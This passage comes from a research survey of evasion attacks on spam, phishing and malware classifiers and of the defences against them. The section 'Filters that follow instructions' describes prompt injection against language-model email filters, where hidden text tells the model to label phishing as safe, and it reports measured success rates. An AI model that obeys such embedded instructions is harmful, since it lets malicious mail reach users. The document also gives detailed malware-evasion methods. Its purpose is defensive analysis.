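One defence is to treat a word's disguise as evidence of spam. Graham-Cumming reports in *Pseudo-words for spam detection in an unmodified Naive Bayesian Text Classifier* that POPFile initially did poorly against spam. He then added code that recognised features such as a disguised word and passed each one to the filter as if it were another word in the message. This, together with better code for parsing messages, raised the program's accuracy to more than 99.8%. An ordinary typing error is weak evidence of spam, but a disguised drug name is strong evidence, so disguising a suspicious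 word may give the filter stronger evidence than the original word would have.

Google's answer was RETVec, a replacement for the table. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, describe how it works:

1. The program takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes the code of each one as 24 binary digits. This works for every character in the standard computer alphabet, so no word is unknown.
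2. A small neural network compresses the result into 256 numbers.
3. In training, this network receives pairs of versions of the same word, most of them with errors added, and learns to give both versions similar numbers. The training words came from 157 languages, and the errors affected up to a quarter of a word's characters.

A filter that uses RETVec should respond to a misspelt word much as it would to the correct one. Bursztein and colleagues tested this with a small language model that sorted 1,000 news articles by topic. Three published attacks altered characters to make the model choose the wrong topic. On average, the attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time with SentencePiece, a common method that splits words into fragments, and 44.8% of the time with RETVec. Even with RETVec, the model's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 51.7%. Missing letters caused the most trouble.

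The more relevant test used Google's own spam data. Bursztein and colleagues replaced SentencePiece with RETVec in a model from Google's mail filter and changed nothing else. With 0.80% of legitimate messages wrongly flagged, the share of spam caught rose by about 0.51 percentage points, which was 38% of the spam the old version had missed. These figures imply that the old version missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%.

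Google announced that RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, which is probably the same result. The figure can't be literal, because a filter that already catches nearly 99% of spam can't catch 38% more. Google also reports 19.4% fewer false positives and 83% less use of the specialised chips that run the model. The lower chip use matters because a provider has to run its filter on every incoming message.

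### Copying a commercial filter

Some filters write their scores into the header of each message. In 2019, the security researchers Pearce and Landers used such scores to copy a filter sold by Proofpoint, a mail security company. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), they describe their program as stealing scored messages and building a "copy-cat model for abuse".

This was a transfer attack with a substitute, as described earlier for image classifiers. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of a public case record, describes the steps. Pearce and Landers collected messages with their scores and chose one score to predict. It ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in a message, regardless of order. They could then query the network as often as they liked, without sending any mail, to learn which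 words raised or lowered the score. They used what they learned to write messages that received better scores from the real product.

An outsider could see the scores through returned mail. When someone wrote to a nonexistent address, the filter scored the message and passed it on to the customer's mail server. That server found no such mailbox and could return the message with the scores still in its header.

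The US government's vulnerability database includes an entry on the flaw, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), which describes the attacker's goal as delivering malicious mail. The case record reports that the researchers actually bypassed the live system, but it gives no success rate.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said the copied score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam. It also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers used a second spam engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient in real time. These objections are technically sound, although Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. A better score on one component does not guarantee delivery, and a copy made from old scores becomes less accurate with every update. Customers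 could close the leak by rejecting mail to non-existent addresses before it reached their own server, or by leaving the scores out of the header.

### Rewording without losing the reader

Every disguise has a drawback for the spammer. Odd spellings look careless in a message that claims to come from a bank, and a paragraph of unrelated good words may puzzle the reader. Dalvi and colleagues accounted for this in their game by penalizing each change. In their synonym test, the need to keep the message's meaning limited the attack, and replacing words got fewer messages past the ordinary filter than adding words did. But replacement was harder to defend against because it removed the bad words.

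Language models have removed much of this difficulty because they can reword a whole message in fluent, businesslike prose. Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, found that phishing messages written by language models shared more of their vocabulary with legitimate mail than older phishing did. They also summarise two earlier studies. Bethany and colleagues ran an 11-month test on about 9,000 staff members, in which messages written by language models worked as well as those written by people, and nearly 10% of recipients gave away their login details. Hazell produced more than 600 personalised messages aimed at British members of parliament for less than a cent each.

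It is less clear how well this defeats existing filters. Eskandarian and colleagues say that models trained only on traditional phishing fail to detect the new kind. But they also cite work by Nahmias and colleagues in which a detector trained only on older phishing and harmless mail caught 96% of a set of phishing messages written by language models. That detector used several large language models to analyse each message for methods of persuasion. Rewording a message doesn't hide that it urges its reader to act quickly or trust an authority, but analysing every message this way takes a lot of computing power.

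Eskandarian and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. They trained a larger model on phishing written by people and by language models, then trained a small network of 4.5 million weights to imitate it. On mixed mail, the small network came within 1 to 2.5 points (out of 100) of much larger models on a combined measure of errors, and ran 80% to 95% faster.

### Filters that follow instructions

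Language models increasingly filter email too, according to Proofpoint's *Introducing emailbench*. The operator gives the model an instruction, such as to decide whether a message is phishing, followed by the message. The model receives both as one stream of text and has no completely reliable way to tell which parts to obey. This allows prompt injection, in which the material a language model examines contains text written to be treated as an instruction. A sender can, for example, include a sentence telling the model to classify the message as safe. Malware authors can try the same trick on a model that examines programs.

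Such a sentence would look very strange to a human reader, but an attacker can hide it, for example by making the text the same colour as the background. Spammers can hide good words in the same way. A filter can counter both tricks by examining only what the recipient will see, or by treating hidden text as a warning sign, much as POPFile did with disguised words.

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested three models whose makers have since released newer ones. Of 1,000 phishing and 1,000 safe messages, GPT-4o classified 95% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%. For the rewording attack, Hasan and colleagues took phishing messages that all three models had recognised and had GPT-4o rewrite them in professional language. They also injected instructions into both original and rewritten messages. The table gives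 the share of phishing messages that each model then labelled as safe.

| Attack | Messages | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten in business language | 189 | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Original text with one injected instruction | 1,000 | 4.2% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| Rewritten text with six kinds of injected instruction, one at a time | 1,134 | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

The second row provides little evidence about prompt injection because Hasan and colleagues do not report how many of those 1,000 messages each model missed without the instruction. Ordinary mistakes therefore count as successful attacks. Grok-3 misclassified 12% of the balanced set without any attack.

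The first and third rows allow a better comparison because they use the same rewritten messages. Adding an instruction made the attack less successful against two of the three models. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% of the rewritten messages, but only 2.9% when they included an instruction to label them safe. The models probably treated the instruction as a sign of phishing. Only Grok-3 missed more messages with the instruction, and it still missed fewer than 2%. The paper's conclusion gives success rates of 10% to 40%, but no evasion attack in its tables succeeded more than 12.7% of the time.

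These injected instructions were short and blunt, and were not adapted to each model. An attacker who could query the filter might find wording that works better. If the model can only answer "phishing" or "safe", a successful injection lets one bad message through, but an assistant that reads the same message and can also send mail or open files could do much more harm.

Hasan and colleagues translated 170 safe messages and 9 phishing messages into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The models still caught at least eight of the nine phishing messages in every language, so translation did not help the attacker. But they flagged far more safe messages than in English. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 12 messages in English, 4 of them safe, and 61 in Bangla, 52 of them safe. A provider with Bangla-speaking customers could not use such a filter without changing it, and making it more lenient would let more phishing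 through.

### Evidence outside the wording

All the models in that test were given only the text of each message. Working filters also use the sender's reputation, which depends on how much mail has come from the same server or domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) and how recipients reacted to it. They check links against lists of known malicious sites, and may open the linked page and run a separate detector on it, which attackers can also try to fool.

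Authentication shows whether a message comes from the domain it names. The SPF standard lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and DKIM lets those servers sign each message cryptographically. DMARC links these checks to the sender address the recipient sees and lets the owner ask other servers to reject messages that fail. Rewording a message does not affect these checks. A phisher can still register a similar-looking domain and authenticate it correctly, but a new domain has not yet built a good reputation.

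How much this evidence helps depends on how the filter combines it with the wording. In the worked example, the message's score fell to −1 after the spammer added ten words. Suppose the message also comes from an unknown server, worth +1.5, and links to a domain registered the day before, worth +2. The total is then 2.5, and the filter blocks it. But if the filter just adds up the scores, six more good words bring the total down to −0.5. Lowd and Meek's filters already included features from message headers, and good words still got spam past them. The evidence is harder to evade when it works as a separate rule, because then no amount of innocent text can make up for a link to a known phishing site.

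User reports mainly limit large campaigns. When enough recipients mark a message as spam, the provider can block the remaining copies and retrain the filter, so a good disguise may work only briefly. Personal filters restrict the spammer further, since a message that reaches the spammer's own test account may still be blocked in other accounts. A phisher who writes to only ten people avoids most of these limits, because there may be no reports until someone has given away a password.

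Mail from a hijacked account is even harder to stop because it passes authentication, comes from a sender with a good reputation, and may reach colleagues whose mail system trusts internal messages by default. The attacker can also read old mail for details that make a message convincing. In the study by Bethany and colleagues, messages that used internal information about the organisation obtained login details from 9.76% of recipients, compared with 0.21% for messages that relied on outside information. Researchers have proposed checking whether a message matches the supposed sender's usual writing style, but this check again depends on wording, which the attacker can imitate using the old mail in the account.

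## Disguising a working program from a malware detector

A message with a misspelt word or an odd paragraph at the end is still readable, but one wrong byte can stop a program from starting. The second premise, that the attacker can make the change to the real object, is therefore much harder to meet for malware than for spam. Several well-known attacks did not meet it, because they altered only a description of the program.

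### What a static detector examines

Most static detectors in research use a list of a file's properties. The usual list for Android apps is DREBIN, from 2014. An Android app is a compressed archive of program code, resources such as images, and a manifest, which declares the app's parts and the permissions it needs. DREBIN's software searches the manifest and the code for items such as permissions, web addresses and calls to operating system functions. It records a 1 for each item present and a 0 for each item absent. Researchers often keep only the 10,000 most informative items.

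Like the linear digit reader, the original DREBIN detector adds up weights. Each item present in the app contributes one weight, and the detector flags the app if the sum, its score, is above zero. Items typical of malware have positive weights, and items typical of harmless apps have negative ones. A malware author can therefore lower the score by adding items with negative weights, just as spammers added good words.

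EMBER, a public dataset of Windows files, describes each file by properties such as its size, internal sections, text and imports, which are the Windows functions that a program requests. Imports reveal a lot about a program's purpose. A text editor, for example, has little need for functions that open network tunnels.

MalConv, a neural network that detects malware in Windows files, does not use such a list. It takes a file's raw bytes as input, so nobody has to decide in advance which properties matter.

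### Why image attacks do not carry over

A byte, like a pixel in an ordinary image file, has a value from 0 to 255. If a pixel goes from 116 to 117, it becomes slightly lighter and nobody notices. But the value of a byte in a program is a code, and neighbouring codes can have opposite meanings. On most PCs, the instruction "jump if the two values are equal" has the code 116 and "jump if they are not equal" has the code 117, so the same change would reverse a decision in the program. Other bytes are parts of addresses, and changing one can send the program to the wrong place and crash it.

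The gradient is also less useful. MalConv replaces each byte with a set of learned numbers, and an attacker can use the gradient to calculate how slight changes to those numbers would affect the score. But the changed numbers usually don't correspond to any byte, so the attacker has to choose one of the 256 real values, which may work less well than the attacker calculated.

An attacker can easily work out which entries to change in a program's property list, but then needs a program that has the new list. Software can turn a program into a list, but there is no general way to turn a list back into a program. Many programs can share one list, and some lists belong to no working program.

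A malicious app might steal a phone's contacts and send them out by text message. The detector gives a large positive weight to the permission to send text messages, so an attack on the list changes that entry from 1 to 0. The score falls below zero, so the app evades the detector and the attack counts as a success. But without the permission, the app can no longer send the stolen contacts.

### Four conditions for a working disguise

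Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions that an attack on a real object should meet:

1. The attacker has a way to make the change. They may be able to add code to an app, for example, but not to remove any.
2. The altered program behaves as the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same, so researchers have to choose a set of tests, and the claim is only as good as those tests.
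3. The program looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
4. The change survives preprocessing, such as software that strips out unused code before the detector examines the file.

If an attacker disguises a contact-stealing app by removing its permission to read contacts, the app can no longer steal them. The attacker could instead keep the app's existing permissions and add a harmless one that it never uses. The app would still work and steal contacts, but a simple check for unused permissions could undo the disguise.

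An edit also rarely changes only the property the attacker had in mind. To add a harmless web address by copying code from another app, the attacker may have to copy everything that code depends on, and each copied part can add properties of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If $x$ is the original list, $\delta$ the intended change and $\eta$ the side effects, the detector receives

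$$x' = x + \delta + \eta.$$

An edit's side effects can raise the score as well as lower it. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi et al., 2026) gives an example with two possible edits. Hiding a suspicious item looks better before side effects are counted, but it introduces another suspicious item that cancels out the gain. Adding a harmless item lowers the score by 0.5 and has no side effects, so it is the only edit worth making.

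Pierazzi and colleagues also proved two results relating lists to programs. First, an attack on the program can succeed only if some permitted change to its list would fool the detector, because any disguised program that gets through has a list changed in that way. Second, if such a change exists, an attack on the program can succeed as long as the attacker can set every property to any value without disturbing the others. Someone who controls an image file can do this with pixels, which is why attacks on digital images seldom run into the problem. Malware authors usually can't do it with a program's properties.

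Researchers disagree about how strict the conditions should be. Scano and colleagues accept that the attacker must be able to make the change and that the malware must still work, but they would not require the other two. They say that no machine-learning malware detector yet strips out such additions, and that doing so is harder than it sounds. They also point out that nobody has tested whether the supposedly plausible apps convince analysts. Their view fits better when the attacker only needs to get past an automatic detector, because no person inspects the file. Plausibility matters if the detector passes doubtful files to an analyst.

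### The first attacks on malware classifiers

In 2016, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues attacked a neural malware classifier, using the saliency-map method from work on digits to choose which properties to add to an Android app's list. The attack was white-box, and a later version allowed at most 20 additions. Each addition corresponded to a single line in the manifest, which should leave the app's behaviour unchanged. But Scano and colleagues class the attack among those that changed the list without producing the altered apps, and Pierazzi and colleagues note that a defender could easily find and remove permissions that an app doesn't use.

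Hu and Tan's MalGAN took a similar approach on Windows but did not need access to the detector's internals. It trained one network to imitate the unknown detector and another to add properties to a malicious file's list until the imitation classified it as harmless. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Look Benign* that Hu and Tan did not demonstrate a way to turn these lists back into real Windows files.

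Attacks on MalConv avoided this problem by changing the file itself. In 2018, Kolosnjaji and colleagues used the network's gradient to choose bytes to add to the end of malicious Windows programs, where the computer never executes them. The original code stayed the same, so the program should run as before. However, a defender can cut off the redundant bytes before classifying the file. Suciu and colleagues studied attacks of this kind in 2019, and Dautartas and colleagues cite their work as evidence that adding features of the class the attacker wants to imitate is effective.

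Demetrio and colleagues (2021) inserted content from harmless programs into parts of the file that the malware doesn't use, whereas bytes chosen by gradient need not resemble anything in a real program. Their attack was black-box, so it had to search by submitting altered files to the detector and comparing the results. The search balanced lowering the detector's score against keeping the added content small.

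Anderson and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to choose the edits. The program tried sequences of changes to the headers and sections of real Windows files and received a reward when the detector let a file through. Over many attempts, it chose successful sequences more often. Each type of edit was meant to leave the malware working.

In all of these attacks on real files, the main reason to think the malware still works is that the edits were designed not to break it. This reasoning is strongest for edits to bytes at the end of a file, which the computer ignores, and weaker for edits that change the file's structure.

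### Borrowing code from harmless apps

Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack on DREBIN to meet all four conditions. It copies pieces of code from harmless Android apps into a malicious one. Each piece contains a property with a negative weight and the code that property depends on. The attack places each piece behind a condition that is never true, so the phone never runs it. The condition is hard for analysis software to resolve, which makes the piece difficult to recognise as dead code. To keep the apps plausible, the attack rejects any piece that would add more than one permission or any permission that Android classes as dangerous.

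The tests used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector. DREBIN caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, and the attacker tried to disguise those. Every disguised app the attack produced got past the detector, usually after less than two minutes. The same was true for a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly. But the 100% success rate leaves out apps for which the code-copying software failed. That software completed 89.5% of the apps in the easiest setting and 73.3% in the hardest.

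Pierazzi and colleagues checked that the finished apps would install and start on a simulated phone. They acknowledged that this test could not cover everything an app does, and relied on the attack's design to preserve the malicious behaviour. They had criticised an earlier code-copying attack by Yang and colleagues for breaking most of the apps it altered.

### What happened when researchers ran the apps

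Scano and colleagues tested such claims more strictly. They installed each original app and its disguised version on a real phone and had a program work through the buttons and menus of both in the same way for four minutes, while they recorded crashes and calls to sensitive system functions, such as those for storage and networking. A disguised app passed if it didn't crash, made all the calls the original made, and never ran the added code.

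The published code for the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues built only 4 of 100 apps for DREBIN and none for the hardened version. Scano and colleagues first repaired the code so that it could build all the apps, then made a second repair to remove unnecessary copied code that stopped the apps from running. They also tested disguised apps that Li and Li had released with a 2020 attack, because that attack's software could not produce any from the new data. The last attack in the table is DroidBreaker, which Scano and colleagues developed themselves.

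| Attack | Could be installed | Ran without crashing | Kept its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| After the first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| After the second repair | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Li and Li | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

An app that can be installed may thus still be useless to a criminal. Even after both repairs, about a third of the apps with copied code behaved differently from the originals (the paper's text gives 38 passes, but its table gives 32). Scano and colleagues think the conditions meant to stop the added code from running affected how the apps ran, although adding code that never runs had seemed certain to preserve behaviour.

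The comparison has limits. The older attack depended heavily on the versions of the tools around it, which may explain why its inventors could build most of their apps and Scano and colleagues at first could not. Four minutes may also be too short to trigger malware that waits for a command. Scano and colleagues were testing rivals to their own attack, although they did publish their code. The test may also have been slightly too harsh on DroidBreaker, because two of its four failures came from apps that broke even when unpacked and repacked without changes, and the other two came from gaps in the monitoring.

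DroidBreaker makes smaller edits, adding single items instead of whole blocks of code. It can also hide suspicious items already in the app. Before the attack begins, it tests the possible edits and discards any that prevent the app from being built. With full knowledge of the detector, it fooled DREBIN every time by changing one property on average, and the hardened version by changing 6.2. The repaired code-copying attack changed 20.7 and 26.6 properties, respectively, and made the apps about 24% larger, compared with 0.17% for DroidBreaker.

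In the black-box tests, DroidBreaker received each detector's score and could submit up to 40 versions of an app. It combined and varied the most successful sets of edits. Across four types of detector and two collections of apps, it succeeded on 85% to 100% of 100 malicious apps. After allowing for apps that no longer worked, Scano and colleagues put the range at 78% to 92%. AdvDroidZero, an earlier attack that copies code, succeeded on 30% to 93%, or 17% to 53% after the same adjustment.

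These detectors were research models, and some would be unusable in a product. On one of the collections, more than a quarter of the apps that DREBIN flagged were harmless. Scano and colleagues therefore also submitted their apps to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines. On average, 27% of the engines flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the disguised ones. Giving the apps a new digital signature, which changes the file but not the program code, was enough to lower the figure to 22%, so about a third of the drop did not come from fooling a classifier.

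### Adding imports to Windows programs

Dautartas and colleagues studied imports, which an attacker can add to a Windows program without calling the imported functions. They collected 3,799 files, of which 678 were malware and the rest belonged to five categories of harmless software, such as office programs and security tools. They recorded which of 2,713 imports each file contained. The detector combined four classifiers and caught 87.5% of the malware before any attack.

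The attacker in this study is grey-box. They know which properties the detector uses and have similar training data, but not the detector's weights. For each malicious file, one model picks the harmless category that it already resembles most. A second network then gives every import $j$ a score $s_j$ between 0 and 1 for how much it would help the file pass as a member of that category. The rule for combining the scores with the original list is

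$$\tilde{x}_j = x_j + (1 - x_j)\,s_j.$$

If the program already has the import, $x_j$ is 1 and the result is 1 whatever the score, so the attack can never remove an import. If the import is missing, the result is its score. The attack then adds the missing imports with the highest scores, up to a set number.

To see whether the choice of imports mattered, Dautartas and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. One added the most common imports in the chosen category, and the other added imports at random. The table shows the share of malware that the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs.

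| Imports added | Chosen by the network | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 10 | 59% | 77% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 30 | 16% | 61% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Adding 20 well-chosen imports hid about two-thirds of the malware that the detector had caught, while adding random imports had almost no effect, as with random words in spam. With 20 well-chosen imports, 99% of the files that got through were also classified in the intended category. Results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for 20 imports. The malware had 111 imports on average, so adding 50 lengthens the list by almost half, which a defender might notice.

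Nearly all of these results concern lists, but Dautartas and colleagues added 50 imports to each of ten real malicious files and submitted the files to VirusTotal before and after. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. At least 12 engines still flagged every file. The test had no control like the re-signed apps in the DroidBreaker study, so some of the drop may come from engines that matched only the exact original file and would have missed any altered copy.

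They argue that the altered files still work because every original call still reaches the same function, but they do not report running the files and comparing their behaviour. The argument is reasonable, but a similar one about Android apps proved wrong for about a third of the apps.

### Learning when to change and when to submit

DroidBreaker's black-box attack relied on the detector's scores, which a real product may not reveal. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker learns only whether the detector labels an app malicious or harmless. Their system, like Anderson and colleagues', uses reinforcement learning. It trains against a substitute detector, which the attacker has trained on other data, and then applies what it has learned to the real target.

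At each step, REPLICANT either adds a piece of code from a harmless app or submits the current version to the detector. In training, it receives

$$R = \begin{cases} H & \text{if it submits the app and the detector passes it,}\\ -1 & \text{if it submits the app and the detector flags it,}\\ -1 & \text{if it adds a piece of code,} \end{cases}$$

where $H$ is the largest number of steps allowed. Suppose it adds four pieces, submits the app and fails, then adds two more and succeeds. The total reward is $H - 7$. Had it submitted only once, after the sixth piece, it would have received $H - 6$. The system therefore learns to use few changes and few queries.

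McFadden and colleagues drew on 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024 and tested seven detectors with three property lists. They used only malware that all the detectors had caught, and allowed 20 queries per app. They also tried an ordinary transfer attack, which reused the disguises that had fooled the substitute.

| Difference between substitute and target | REPLICANT | Average queries | Disguises made for the substitute |
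|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training examples | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Type of detector | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
| Property list | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
| Type, list and training period | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |
| Average of all 1,764 combinations | 78.8% | 7.4 | 43.3% |

This is strong evidence for the third premise, that the attacker has enough access. The attack on cheque software needed more than 10,000 queries and the software's scores, while REPLICANT needed only a few verdicts and no scores. REPLICANT does require a substitute model, and therefore a large set of labelled apps to train it, but researchers already share such sets.

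Much of the success did not depend on clever choices, since a version that added code and submitted apps at random still succeeded 59.4% of the time on average. With the same pieces of code, the best of the earlier Android attacks reached 65.2%, and the best of five earlier reinforcement-learning attacks, which McFadden and colleagues adapted from Windows, reached about 73%. The detectors also lost accuracy without any attack, because both malware and harmless apps change over time. REPLICANT succeeded on 70.0% of malware from the period when the target was trained, 78.7% from a year later and 95.4% from three years later. A detector that its owner retrains regularly should therefore be harder to fool than these ageing ones were on the later malware.

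The success rates also come from changes to property lists. McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance which properties each piece of code would add, then scored the attack by applying those changes to the app's list. Every piece came from earlier work on copying code between real apps, so the method is closer to a real attack than one that changes entries freely. But Scano and colleagues found that such predictions can be badly wrong. For DREBIN, the older code-copying attack was predicted to change 5 properties per app but changed 20.7, because the copied code brought in properties that the prediction had left out. If REPLICANT's predictions miss similar side effects, or if some of the altered apps stop working, it would disguise less working malware than its success rates indicate.

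## Making malware detectors harder to fool, and what it costs

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more disguised malware but also raises more false alarms, and nearly all the files on an ordinary computer are harmless. If a company scans a million harmless files and 100 malicious ones, a detector that catches 96% of malware would find about 96 of the malicious files.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Malware caught | Share of alarms that are real |
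|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 96 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 96 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 96 | 91% |

Here, even a 1% false-alarm rate means that 99 of every 100 alarms are false. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each one, 10,000 false alarms take more than 800 hours. If the detector removes files automatically, it removes 10,000 harmless files that people may need. An allowlist, which identifies known harmless files by their digital fingerprints, prevents some false alarms but doesn't help with new or rare software.

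Researchers therefore fix the false-alarm rate, usually at 1% or 0.1%, and measure how much malware a detector catches at that rate. Much lower rates are hard to measure. In a test set with 14,000 harmless files, a rate of 0.1% means 14 false alarms, but a rate of 0.001% would probably produce none.

### When added content can't lower the score

Many of the attacks on malware detectors only add content, such as unused imports or code that never runs. A monotonic classifier blocks all of them because nothing an attacker adds can lower its score. The simplest kind adds up weights, none of them negative:

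$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the file has property $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker who only adds properties can change some values from 0 to 1 but none from 1 to 0. If $x'$ is the altered file, then

$$s(x') - s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,(x'_i - x_i) \ge 0.$$

A file that scored above the threshold therefore stays above it, no matter how much the attacker adds or how well they know the detector. The same is true of a neural network if no layer's output can fall when its inputs rise.

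The guarantee fails if an attacker removes a property. Suppose the threshold is 4 and a malicious file has three suspicious properties worth 2, 1.5 and 1, for a score of 4.5. Adding a thousand harmless imports leaves the score at 4.5 or higher, but hiding the property worth 1 lowers it to 3.5, below the threshold. DroidBreaker, the attack on Android detectors described earlier, can hide suspicious items this way. Rewriting code has the same effect because it removes some properties while adding others.

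A monotonic classifier also can't use evidence that a file is harmless. A remote-support tool and a spying program may both record the screen, and an ordinary detector can clear the tool because of what else it contains. A monotonic one either flags the tool or needs a threshold so high that it misses a lot of malware.

*Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) measured this cost on classifiers that examined which files and system settings a program accessed. An ordinary neural classifier caught less than 10% of malware once each malicious program made three extra harmless accesses. The monotonic version was immune to such additions, but it caught only 33% of undisguised malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it could only be useful alongside other detectors.

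Fleshman and colleagues proposed removing negative weights from MalConv, the network that reads a file's raw bytes. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) report in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* that this made it only slightly less accurate. But they also cite a proof that the restriction fails if the network ends by comparing a harmless score with a malicious score, because added content can then raise the harmless score through positive weights alone. A version released for a public competition had this flaw, and Gibert and colleagues could not reproduce the original results.

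### Training on attacked programs

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels, requires a large supply of attacked programs. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues reported that their slowest attack took more than an hour on average to produce one such program, and a single pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. They stopped each attack early, fixed slow code and divided the work among more than 140 processes on 13 servers. A pass then took between one and ten days.

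Researchers trained MalConv against three white-box attacks. One replaces instructions with equivalent ones, another moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and the third appends bytes that never run. All three use MalConv's gradient to choose changes that lower its score.

In a follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024), Lucas, Lin and colleagues compared the most robust detector from each type of training with one trained with GreedyBlock, a method that needs less computing. The table gives each attack's success rate on 100 malicious programs. The rates for moved code and appended bytes are averages over three limits on file growth (1%, 3% and 5%). The column for malware caught covers unaltered files at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the computing time is the total for all processes.

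| Trained on | Replaced instructions | Moved code | Appended bytes | Malware caught | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files only | 26% | 90% | 83% | 96% | not given |
| Replaced instructions | 7% | 74% | 86% | 96% | 341 days |
| Moved code | 13% | 8% | 54% | 93% | 117 days |
| Appended bytes | 19% | 65% | 35% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three | 13% | 14% | 21% | 91% | 173 days |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 10% | 13% | 96% | 11 days |

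Training against one attack often helped against the others, but not always. Training on moved code made appended bytes less effective, probably because both attacks insert runs of bytes chosen to mislead the network. Training on replaced instructions did not help against appended bytes. The detector trained on all three attacks caught 49% of malware altered in ways that were not in its training, such as renaming and adding file sections, compared with 23% for the original detector.

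The attacks used in training had to be neither too weak nor too strong. Training on files whose code was moved at random, without using the gradient, only lowered that attack's success rate from 90% to 78%. When Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained on files with up to 5% appended bytes, the detector caught just 17% of unaltered malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Training with a limit of 1% worked better, even against attacks that added more.

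GreedyBlock saves time by altering training files without keeping them runnable, which is acceptable because a static detector never runs them. It finds the parts of a file that most affect the verdict and overwrites up to five blocks there with misleading bytes. During training, the method also switches off random parts of the network and its input, so that the network learns not to rely on a few bytes. The result in the table probably overstates the detector's robustness somewhat, because Lucas, Lin and colleagues trained 375 versions and picked the most robust one using the same 100 programs that produced the result. Attacking all those versions took several months.

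These figures do not guarantee protection against a new attack. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) cites work by Zainab and colleagues in which adversarial training helped in some cases but did not consistently protect against varied attacks.

### Letting parts of the file vote

Hiding random parts of a file from the detector can remove some of an attacker's changes. Lucas, Pai and colleagues hid a random quarter of each program's code bytes before classifying it. The success rate of the moved-code attack fell from 86% to 65%, but the share of unaltered malware caught at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% fell from 96% to 56%.

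Randomised smoothing makes many reduced copies of a file. A classifier trained on such copies judges each one, and the majority vote decides. A small change to the file can affect only some of the votes, which makes certified robustness possible.

Gibert and colleagues use a version without randomness. It cuts the file into chunks of $z$ bytes and classifies each chunk separately. Let $n_m$ be the number of chunks judged malicious and $n_b$ the number judged harmless, with a tie counting as malicious. An attacker who overwrites $p$ consecutive bytes can affect at most

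$$\Delta = \left\lceil \frac{p}{z} \right\rceil + 1$$

chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. The extra 1 is there because the altered bytes may start in the middle of a chunk. Each vote that changes takes one from the malicious side and gives one to the harmless side, so the lead shrinks by two. The verdict is therefore certain to survive if

$$n_m - n_b \ge 2\Delta.$$

Adding content is different because it doesn't change the votes of the original chunks. The method first pads each part of the file to a whole number of chunks, so that added content can't shift the chunk boundaries in other parts. An attacker who adds $k$ chunks can add at most $k$ harmless votes, so the verdict stays the same if $n_m - n_b \ge k$.

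Suppose a file of 1,000,000 bytes is cut into 100 chunks of 10,000 bytes, and the vote is 64 to 36 for malicious. Changing 14 votes would produce a 50–50 tie, which still counts as malicious. An attacker therefore cannot change the verdict by overwriting up to 130,000 consecutive bytes, which touch at most 14 chunks, or by adding 28 chunks (280,000 bytes), which at worst makes the vote 64 to 64. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker adds a 29th chunk. It is also weaker against scattered changes, since 13 separate patches of 10,000 bytes could affect 26 chunks instead of 14.

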